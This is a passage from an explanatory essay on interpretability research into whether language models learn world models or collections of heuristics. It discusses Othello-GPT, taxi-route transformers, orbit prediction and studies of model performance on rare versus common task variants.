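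There is good evidence for this in addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of the helix's periodic and linear parts. The modelled values gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real ones. One of the 28 neurons in Llama shows the connection particularly clearly. Like other neurons in Llama 3 models, it multiplies two scores. On questions about hours, one score responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The neuron resembles one entry in a table of remainders, and it writes its result to the period-5 circle.

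This reconciliation doesn't explain every heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons for results divisible by 8, for identical operands and for small sets of unrelated results, which don't follow naturally from circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Some of these neurons may matter mainly for multiplication or division, where the helix also did less well. But Haiku also has features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95, and these don't fit a small set of periods either.

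Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, give another reason for caution. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on month questions with sums of up to 96, and it got 36.3 per cent right. They then trained the model to place the starting month and the number of added months more accurately on their circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, slightly better than the 71.9 per cent they achieved by training on the answers. However, when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, it got just 37.3 per cent right, so the training must have made other useful changes.

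This suggests that the circles don't explain all of the model's performance, but it is weaker evidence about the addition step. The improved circles represented the two numbers to be added, but Feucht and colleagues found that many errors occurred after the model had reached the right sum. More accurate inputs would not help the model convert a sum such as 30 into the correct month, June.

A better test of the reconciliation would be to rotate the circles for the sum without enlarging them. If the important neurons all respond to the same code, rotating every circle by the angle for adding 3 should change their activity to the pattern for the larger sum and raise the answer by 3. If many neurons instead rely on separate cues, they should continue to promote the original answer. Feucht and colleagues ran a similar test, but they enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size, which could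 have masked the effect of any such cues.

If a range neuron's only input is a period-100 circle and it activates for results from 150 to 180, it must also activate for results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. If it activates in only one of those ranges, it must also receive information about size from another source, such as the helix's linear part, a circle with a longer period or a separate heuristic.

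## Board games, streets and orbits: an internal model or many local rules

The evidence on addition in large language models fits both a general method and a bag of heuristics. Researchers can test a similar question with less ambiguity in small worlds, where they know every possible state and the rule for getting from one to the next. They train a network on sequences from such a world, like the moves of a game or the turns of a taxi ride. Then they check whether the network has learned a world model, meaning that it internally represents the world's states and how they change, and uses that representation to produce its outputs.

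### An Othello board inside a network trained on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move is written as the square where the new disc goes, but it can also change the discs on several other squares.

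Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Later studies have often used the version described in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which has eight layers and 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Nothing in its training describes the board or the rules. A program picked every move in the training games at random from the legal ones, so the network could learn which moves are legal but not which are good. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, yet the network's top choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves.

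Li and colleagues trained probes that could read the board from the network's internal state. These probes were nonlinear, so they may have computed part of the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Converting these labels to colours also requires knowing whose turn it is, because a disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or the opponent's on white's turn. As in the parity tasks, neither the label nor the turn determines the colour by itself, and a weighted sum of the two can't determine it either.

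Both teams also showed that the network uses this board. When they edited the internal state so that the probe decoded a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reported near-perfect results with simple edits along the probe's directions, after which the network proposed only moves that were legal on the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. Other researchers have found board states inside transformers trained on chess.

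### How the network computes the board

None of these tests shows how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board from a list of moves. In 2024, researchers who traced the computation found evidence that the model uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board.

One neuron in the second layer activates when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, hold discs. It then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. It does this whichever player owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the record. The network doesn't reuse this rule for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes more exact rules, each of which applies when a certain number of discs in a certain direction lie between the new disc and another of the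 same colour.

Other neurons link the board to legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. In the middle and later layers, 610 neurons each detected a group of patterns for one square with almost no misses or false alarms. Ablating one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, which fits the idea that several neurons support each move. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far, which is also a useful heuristic because corner squares are never legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal later.

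The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was a bag of heuristics. The structure of a transformer gives a reason to expect one. Each layer can read only what earlier layers have written at previous positions, and Othello-GPT mostly finishes the board at around its sixth layer. By the time a layer can read the finished board from the previous move, the current board needs to be finished too, so it is too late to use the obvious algorithm of taking the previous board and flipping the trapped discs. The network therefore has to work from partly computed boards, and rules that are probably right are a natural way to do that.

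The board and the bag of heuristics are compatible because the probes and edits establish what the network represents and uses, while the neuron studies describe how it computes that representation. A similar relationship has been suggested for addition, where many neurons that look like separate heuristics may read and write a shared circular code. Local rules can also be exact. A network with the right board and a detector for each of the 1,036 patterns would never propose an illegal move, even if it had no general rule about trapping discs.

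### A taxi model and its impossible map

In Othello, the network's behaviour and its internal state both suggested that it had a world model. Manhattan is a harder case, because a network that predicted the next move almost perfectly produced a map that made no sense.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, started from real taxi pickups and drop-offs and generated routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or north-east, followed by an end token. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes through a map with slightly altered distances, and on random walks.

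All three models did well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new origin-destination pairs.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of an internal model, using a game based on Connect Four as an example. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with space is a legal choice. With 1,000 rows, a model that has no information about the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns that tall are rarely full.

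They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same directions from then on. The compression score measures how often it does. If two routes lead to different states, some continuation is legal from only one of them, and the distinction scores measure whether the model finds it. The random-walk model scored almost perfectly on distinction but only 0.50 on compression. The other two models scored 0.10 or less on compression and did poorly on distinction too.

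Next, they asked the random-walk model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and tried to draw a map that fit them. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and many that would need flyovers to pass over others. As a check, they took routes from the real map and added random errors at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just random errors.

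Detours also made the models less reliable. When a detour replaced the shortest-route model's choice with its least preferred legal turn at 1 per cent of steps, the model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. The random-walk model coped much better, but it too became unreliable when detours came at three-quarters of the steps. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

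Their Othello results show how much the training data matters. A network trained on random games did well on the compression, distinction and detour tests, while one trained on championship games did badly on all three, even though the two had looked similar on the earlier tests.

### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk model and found what they call a highly faithful map. For each intersection, they averaged the model's internal state over many visits, subtracted the average state for all intersections, and used the resulting direction as a feature for that intersection. At layer 18, these features identified the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

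To test whether the model uses these features, they tried to "teleport" the taxi by subtracting the feature for its real position and adding the feature for an intersection one move from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then made the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never made that move without the edit, and made it in only 8 per cent of cases when they used random intersection features.

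The researchers also tested whether the model had learned which streets connect the intersections. When they added an intersection's feature and gave the model a legal move, the feature that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets. For 93.3 per cent, the correct one was among the top five of more than 4,500 candidates. They also trained probes to read the next intersection from the model's state during ordinary rides, and these were right 89.2 per cent of the time for intersections left out of the probes' training. Chance would give far less than 1 per cent in either test.

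The model works out its current position from its recent ones. On rides of about 30 moves, removing the position information from all earlier steps cut the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Keeping that information for the last six positions brought accuracy back up to 91.7 per cent.

To choose among legal moves, the model uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular code for the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi went that way, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the model still followed the streets, with at least 99.5 per cent of its moves legal, but the share of long rides that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

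The other two taxi models look very different inside.

| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection read by a probe | Rides completed despite frequent detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest with altered distances | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The evidence for an accurate internal map therefore covers only the random-walk model. The models trained on shortest routes can track direction well enough to use it, but their maps are poor on these measures, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about them largely holds. Shortest routes never contain a wrong turn, so training on them does less to teach a model what happens after one.

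### Interference and affordance packing

If the random-walk model has a good map, something else must cause its illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to superposition, which means that the model stores more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart. The model's state has 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation among its 4,516 intersection features lies in 244 of them. The features therefore overlap, and activating one partly activates others.

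A wrong feature's strength is roughly the true feature's strength multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, plus noise. A feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.67 on average. If the true feature has a strength of 509, the level to which the researchers restored weakened signals, its neighbour has a strength of about 341, which is 168 lower. If the true signal drops to 171, the gap shrinks to 56. Typical noise is between 50 and 90, so the model can easily treat one intersection as the other. When the signal is weak, an unrelated feature can also exceed it, because the largest of thousands of noisy readings will be well above the typical level.

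Many of these mistakes are harmless. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their affordances, the moves that are legal there. For 91 per cent of intersections, the feature was closer to the average of its own group than to any other group's average. They call this affordance packing. If the model confuses two intersections that both allow only north and east, its next move will still be legal, and it can then use the recent positions to recover.

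The packing seems to begin as an early stage of learning. In a smaller random-walk model, the features gave the exact set of legal moves for 99 per cent of intersections by step 5,000, when only 40 per cent of intersections were reliably identifiable. The model apparently grouped intersections by their legal moves first and distinguished those within each group later. Success on the detour test rose later still, from 29 per cent of rides at step 10,000 to 77 per cent at step 300,000.

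Vafa and colleagues' tests put the model in situations where its position signal is weak. In the routes behind the impossible map, which Beckmann and colleagues call the "stress test", the origin and destination are typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. The model made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of stress rides. More than half of these errors happened after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. Such states make up 5.4 per cent of the stress test but only 0.1 per cent of rides like those in training.

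The detour test has a similar effect. A single forced move disturbed the position signal no more than an ordinary move did. But the legal turn the model rates least likely usually leads away from the destination, so repeated detours leave the taxi far from its goal late in the ride, on a route that would be very unusual in the training data.

The compression score depends on how far away the destination is, as well as on whether the model recognizes that two routes lead to the same intersection. Of the 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, 94 failed the compression test, yet the model correctly identified the shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair. The errors arose later, during the long continuations. When they kept the routes the same and only moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

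They tested this explanation by repairing the signal. Clearing the noise from the position features just before an illegal move cut the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure. They also reran the full tests, adding the correct intersection's feature after every move.

| Test | Original model | Position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
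| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Giving the model its correct position wouldn't help if its map were scrambled, so these improvements are good evidence for the map. However, more than a quarter of detour rides still fail, and the improvements depend on the researchers supplying the correct position.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as recovering a world. Vafa and colleagues define it as producing exactly the sequences that are legal in that world. The taxi model fails by that definition, and the later study doesn't change this. But the later study does undermine the inference that a model that produces impossible routes must have an impossible map, because the taxi model has a largely correct map and sometimes tracks its position on it incorrectly.

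### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

Positions in physics vary continuously, whereas a street map has a finite number of intersections, and several physical theories can predict the same observations. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a gravitational force that also applies to falling objects, tides and much else.

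Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems outside its training data. To find out whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they developed the inductive-bias probe, which tests how a model generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples.

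The simplest version uses yes-or-no labels. In Othello, for example, the researchers assign each board position a random label, train the model on a small set of labelled games, and see how it labels others. They repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction, given the same state)

distinguishing state = P(different predictions, given different states)

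If the model builds on the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same position should get the same label. A model that gives every game the same label scores 1 on the first measure but 0 on the second. Even a perfect model would score about one half on the second, because two random labels match half the time.

In the orbit study, the new task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point in its path. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model predicted the force poorly after training on a small set of examples. Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted its predictions and found ones that did not resemble Newton's law and differed between sets of solar systems. They conclude that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one law.

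On Othello and a simpler task of tracking a position along a line of states, models tended to treat two states alike if they had the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues count this against the models. But affordance packing would produce the same tendency, and the random-walk taxi model shows it despite having an accurate map, so the tendency doesn't prove that a model lacks the full state.

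### Continuing an ellipse or calculating a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model failed to find forces because of how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The intervals together covered 100 times the distance from the earth to the sun, so each was about two million kilometres wide. Every token started with a random embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring intervals were initially no more alike than those of distant ones. The model had to learn from examples which positions were close together.

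It learned this only roughly. The best linear reading of a coordinate from the trained embeddings explained 86 per cent of its variation, and in that reading a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A model can't calculate a force that depends on distance if it can't measure distance accurately. In small experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share followed

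1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals would then take about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same accuracy.

They removed the problem by giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With numbers, small errors build up because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and eventually the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the model to cope with such errors. With the right amount of noise, models that used numbers predicted orbits better than models that used tokens at every training set size.

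These better models still did not represent forces well when they could see 100 past positions. But a linear probe could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from them, explaining 99.8 per cent of the variation. When Liu and colleagues restricted the model to the last two positions, the probe explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in force but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the shape of the ellipse.

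It helps to see how each method works. With the sun at the origin, every point (x, y) on an elliptical orbit satisfies

distance from sun = p + qx + sy

for some constants p, q and s. Three positions are enough to find the constants, and with 100 positions the errors largely average out. A model can then predict the next position by continuing around the curve.

The method based on force needs only the last two positions and the acceleration due to gravity:

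next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the acceleration points towards the sun and equals 1 divided by the square of the distance. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. Its acceleration is now −1 in the x direction, which contributes −0.04 when multiplied by the square of the time step. The formula gives the next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

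The result for short contexts is less surprising than it looks, because the same formula can be rearranged to give the acceleration from three successive positions. A model that accurately predicts the next position from the last two must therefore have something very close to the force in its state. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem to one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position. Their probes show that the force can be read from the model's state, but not that the model would apply the same law to a new task, which the inductive-bias probe was meant to test.

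With long contexts, continuing an ellipse gave lower errors than calculating forces because it was less sensitive to noise. Training a model only to predict orbits therefore favors Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a force-based model would work in situations far outside its training. If a second star passed through the system, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse, but a model that calculated forces could in principle add the star's pull.

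### The structure that suits the task and the network

A network may also represent a world in a form that researchers don't expect. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found this with Sudoku, in which each row, column and 3-by-3 box of a grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, they trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps a program took to solve puzzles. The transformer solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles.

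The network had organised the grid by row, column and box, the groups that the rules refer to. Probes for whether a given digit was present in one of these groups were perfectly accurate in the middle layers, while linear probes for the digit in each cell never got above 80 per cent accuracy.

This form suits the task because a 5 can go in an empty cell only if its row, column and box all lack a 5, so three yes-or-no facts determine whether it is allowed. These facts don't include the positions of the existing 5s. Kniazev and Fijalkow confirmed that the network uses these facts. They edited its internal state to indicate that a digit was already present in the row, column and box of the cell it was about to fill, and the network changed its top choice in 99 per cent of cases. They also found neurons in the last layer that each activate when only one digit is possible in a particular cell.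 As in Othello, the network has both a structured representation of the board and rules that apply to single squares.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* shows that the type of network matters as well. The 2026 study trained small networks to predict random walks on a grid. In the simplest case, the walker takes 20 steps and must end where it began. If it is two squares to the right of the start with 14 steps left, it has a 33 per cent chance of going left, an 18 per cent chance of going right, and a 24.5 per cent chance each of going up or down. These probabilities depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps left, so the order of its earlier steps doesn't matter.

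The transformers computed the position in their first attention layer. Each of the four moves had a vector, with opposite moves pointing in opposite directions, and attention averaged the vectors. After two moves to the right and one up, for example, the average is two-thirds right and one-third up, which is the displacement divided by the number of moves. This representation of position was nearly the same in networks trained on walks with different endpoints. The feed-forward layer then turned the representation into the probabilities for each kind of walk.

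One variant placed obstacles so that from three different squares the walker could go only up or down, with equal probability. A transformer could have predicted the next step without distinguishing these squares, but it still represented them differently. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, predicted the walks equally well. Their states also contained the walker's position, but mixed with other information rather than in a separate stage.

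### What each test can detect

The conflicting verdicts on these networks come partly from tests that measure different things.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next moves | Errors in the immediate prediction | A model with no information about the state can pass |
| Compression and distinction | Inconsistent behaviour over longer sequences | A faulty map and a weak position signal can give the same score |
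| Linear probe | Information stored along a fixed direction | The information may take another form, or the model may not use it |
| Editing the internal state | Whether the output depends on a representation | How the model computed that representation |
| Inductive-bias probe | Which structure the model draws on for a new task | The model may have a structure that the new training doesn't draw on |

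A good compression score can also mislead. Early in training, the smaller taxi model scored 0.40 although fewer than 2 per cent of its stress rides stayed on the streets. The test measures only whether the model's predictions after the two routes agree, and this model made the same wrong predictions after both.

A more accurate probe doesn't always give more effective edits. In the model trained on shortest routes, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Beckmann and colleagues' averaged features. But edits to teleport the taxi worked in 20.5 per cent of cases with the probe's directions and 35.5 per cent with the averaged features. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* makes a related criticism, that linear probes on Othello-GPT mainly pick up features useful for classification.

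The choice of test matters most for large language models, where researchers rarely know what the internal state should contain. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues would be consistent with each set, and its compression score was 0.21. Given the taxi study, a score like that can't show whether GPT-4 failed to represent the possible plans or represented them but failed to use them reliably. Llama 3 70B performed similarly, solving 98 per cent of puzzles and scoring 0.25. Its parameters are public, so researchers could examine its internal state to find out which explanation applies to it.

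## Where learned rules fail, and what writing out the steps changes

The taxi model often failed in situations that were rare in its training rides. If language models also rely on rules fitted to common inputs, they should be less accurate on rare tasks than on common ones that are equally hard. A general algorithm would work equally well on both.

### The lookup table theory

Tom Cunningham makes a strong version of this prediction in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft from April 2026. He proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Models have more training data than people but generalise from it less well, so rarity should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. His example is "chmess", or chess with altered rules. A typical person might be somewhat better at chess than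 at chmess, but the gap would be much larger for a typical language model.

The name is slightly misleading because the theory covers anything similar enough to the training data, so it describes something closer to a set of heuristics than a strict lookup table. It also allows for combinations of tasks. Few texts ask for both 132 × 832 and the capital of Bolivia, but a model can split that request into two common tasks. Long tasks are harder under this theory because they have more parts that might be rare. If 2 per cent of the steps in a typical project were too rare for the model, it would finish 82 per cent of ten-step projects but only 13 per cent of hundred-step ones.

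Cunningham doesn't name a result that would refute the theory, and the phrase "sufficiently similar" makes the theory easy to defend, because after any success a supporter can say that the training data must have contained something similar. A fair test would measure rarity in advance, for example by counting examples in web text, and compare tasks of equal difficulty. It would count against the theory if models did as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones, unless the scores were too high to show a difference, or if chess players who switched to chmess lost as much skill as the models did.

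### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, ran tests of roughly this kind on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their main example was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 2 turns "cat" into "ecv". Web forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. A shift of 3 is common in writing about ciphers because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the simplest example.

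The researchers told the models which shift to use, gave them one example and asked them to decode 100 ordinary sentences. GPT-4 got 82 per cent right with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. It also scored below 3 per cent on all the remaining shifts except 13 (rot-13). Other pairs of tasks gave similar results.

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
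|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, adding "-ay" | 39% | Add "-uv" instead | 13% |

Counting back two letters is no harder than counting back thirteen, so a model that had learned the general method should manage both. GPT-4's scores look more like those of a model that had learned a separate table of 26 letters for each common cipher and had none for a shift of 2.

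Sorting numbers served as a control. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending and 80 per cent on descending, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself. But frequency doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better with cipher shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, which was by far the most common cipher in the web text the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents.

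McCoy and colleagues also kept the task the same and changed the answer. GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 fell from 51 per cent when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence to 13 per cent when it was an improbable jumble of words. They explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message can produce a given rot-13 text, so the message's familiarity shouldn't matter. But if the model's knowledge of the cipher is imprecise, several messages remain possible, and the model favours the more familiar ones. Suppose the letters favour the right word over a rival by 20 to 1, but the rival is 100 times as common in that context. The rival is then five times as likely, and the right word has a probability of only 17 per cent. If the model knew the cipher more precisely, so that the letters favoured the right word by 1,000 to 1, that probability would rise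 to 91 per cent, even though the rival is more familiar.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. One task was to add two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 47 and 25, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column gives 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 73. Column addition still works if we carry at nine instead of ten, but the heuristic that numbers ending in 7 and 5 have a sum ending in 2 is wrong in base nine.

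All the models did worse under the altered rules, and in arithmetic some went from near-perfect scores to almost zero. To check whether the models had misunderstood the instructions, Wu and colleagues added easier questions, such as which number comes next in base nine. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly and still did badly on the sums. The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten, so the rarity of a base explains the results better than its difficulty does.

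The researchers also ran a test similar to Cunningham's chmess test. They swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked GPT-4 whether a four-move chess opening was legal. GPT-4 did worse than it did with the normal positions.

However, the models usually beat chance under the altered rules, and those that did better on the normal version of a task tended to do better on the altered one. A pure store of familiar answers wouldn't produce either result. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in bases 9, 11 and 16 but didn't close it. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also hypothesize, but did not show, that people would adapt to the new rules given enough time.

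### New numbers and five small kiwis

Some tests change much less than the number base. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. This gave them 50 test sets that required the same reasoning.

Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on these sets were more than 12 percentage points apart. Luck alone could explain a gap of that size, because a model with an independent 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would typically show a gap of about 18 points.

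Changes in the average score are better evidence. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of new versions, perhaps because some of the originals had leaked into their training data. Changing the numbers also lowered scores more than changing the names did. But even in 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B lost almost nothing.

Irrelevant details caused bigger problems. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Details like this lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65 per cent, and o1-preview's fell considerably too. Showing the models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question made no clear difference for several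 of them, though some weaker models improved a lot.

Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute these errors to pattern matching. That is plausible, because nearly every number in a school maths question is needed to answer it, so "use every number" is a good heuristic. But pupils may rely on it too, and without a comparison with people, these results can't show that the weakness is unique to language models.

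### One sum, with and without written steps

A language model uses the same amount of computation for every token, which limits what it can work out in a single pass. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a post that its author labels speculative, points out that a model has no more computation for giving the result of applying SHA-1, a function that scrambles data, 500 times in a row than for completing "the United States of". A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because everything it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass.

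A model that answers 4,785 + 3,217 by writing only the sum, one digit at a time from the left, must first choose between 7 and 8, because the thousands digits add up to 7 and there may be a carry. The hundreds digits and the tens digits each add up to 9, so the carry from 5 + 7 passes through every column and the sum is 8,002.

Suppose the model estimates the carry as Wen and colleagues describe. The carry potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.012 = 1.002, which rounds down to 1. If the second number were 3,214, the potential would be 0.999, so there would be no carry and the answer would be 7,999. The model has to distinguish 1.002 from 0.999 to get the first digit right.

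With written steps, the same sum looks like this:

5 + 7 = 12, write 2, carry 1

8 + 1 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1

7 + 2 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1

4 + 3 + 1 = 8, write 8

Each line adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. There are only 200 combinations, so a small table or a few heuristics can cover them all. The carry is now an exact digit in the text instead of an estimate in the internal state, and attention can copy it into the next calculation. A longer sum needs more lines but no new rules. The model could therefore follow the column algorithm even if each pass used only a lookup table.

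Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested models on all 25 shift ciphers with words from five levels of probability. Writing out the steps substantially improved accuracy, but it remained far from perfect and still depended on how probable the answer was.

Writing out the steps can even make a model less accurate. When Wu and colleagues asked PaLM-2 to think step by step, its accuracy on ordinary base-ten addition fell substantially. They suggest that the model may have memorised the answers without learning how to derive them. They also mention that the instruction may make an easy task seem harder than it is.

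### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1 on many of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed.

Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100 per cent on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9 per cent on those made from second letters. Under the lookup table theory, it might have done this by splitting a rare task into common ones, such as spelling a word and picking out its second letter. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users, so the researchers couldn't check whether it did.

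The researchers could see how many tokens o1 used, though, and it used far more for second letters than for first. It also used more for rare ciphers than for common ones, but about the same number for both versions of the other three tasks. When the researchers made the tasks harder, differences in accuracy came back. If every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

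These figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how large the effects are now. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues give newer examples in a competition proposal, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026). They made several kinds of changes to problems from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which models solve olympiad-level maths problems.

| Model | Change to the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
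|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Reworded with the same meaning | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harmless typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Variables or other names changed | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Altered so that it has no solution | 100% | 10% |

Each row covers one problem, and the researchers chose these cases to show that their changes can mislead strong models. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which would fit ten attempts at each version. If so, luck could easily explain a fall from six correct answers to three, but not a fall from ten to one. The examples make it likely that some 2026 models are still sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter, but we can't tell from them how often this happens. Nobody counted how common each wording was, so the examples also don't directly test the effect of rarity.

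### How much can one step pass to the next?

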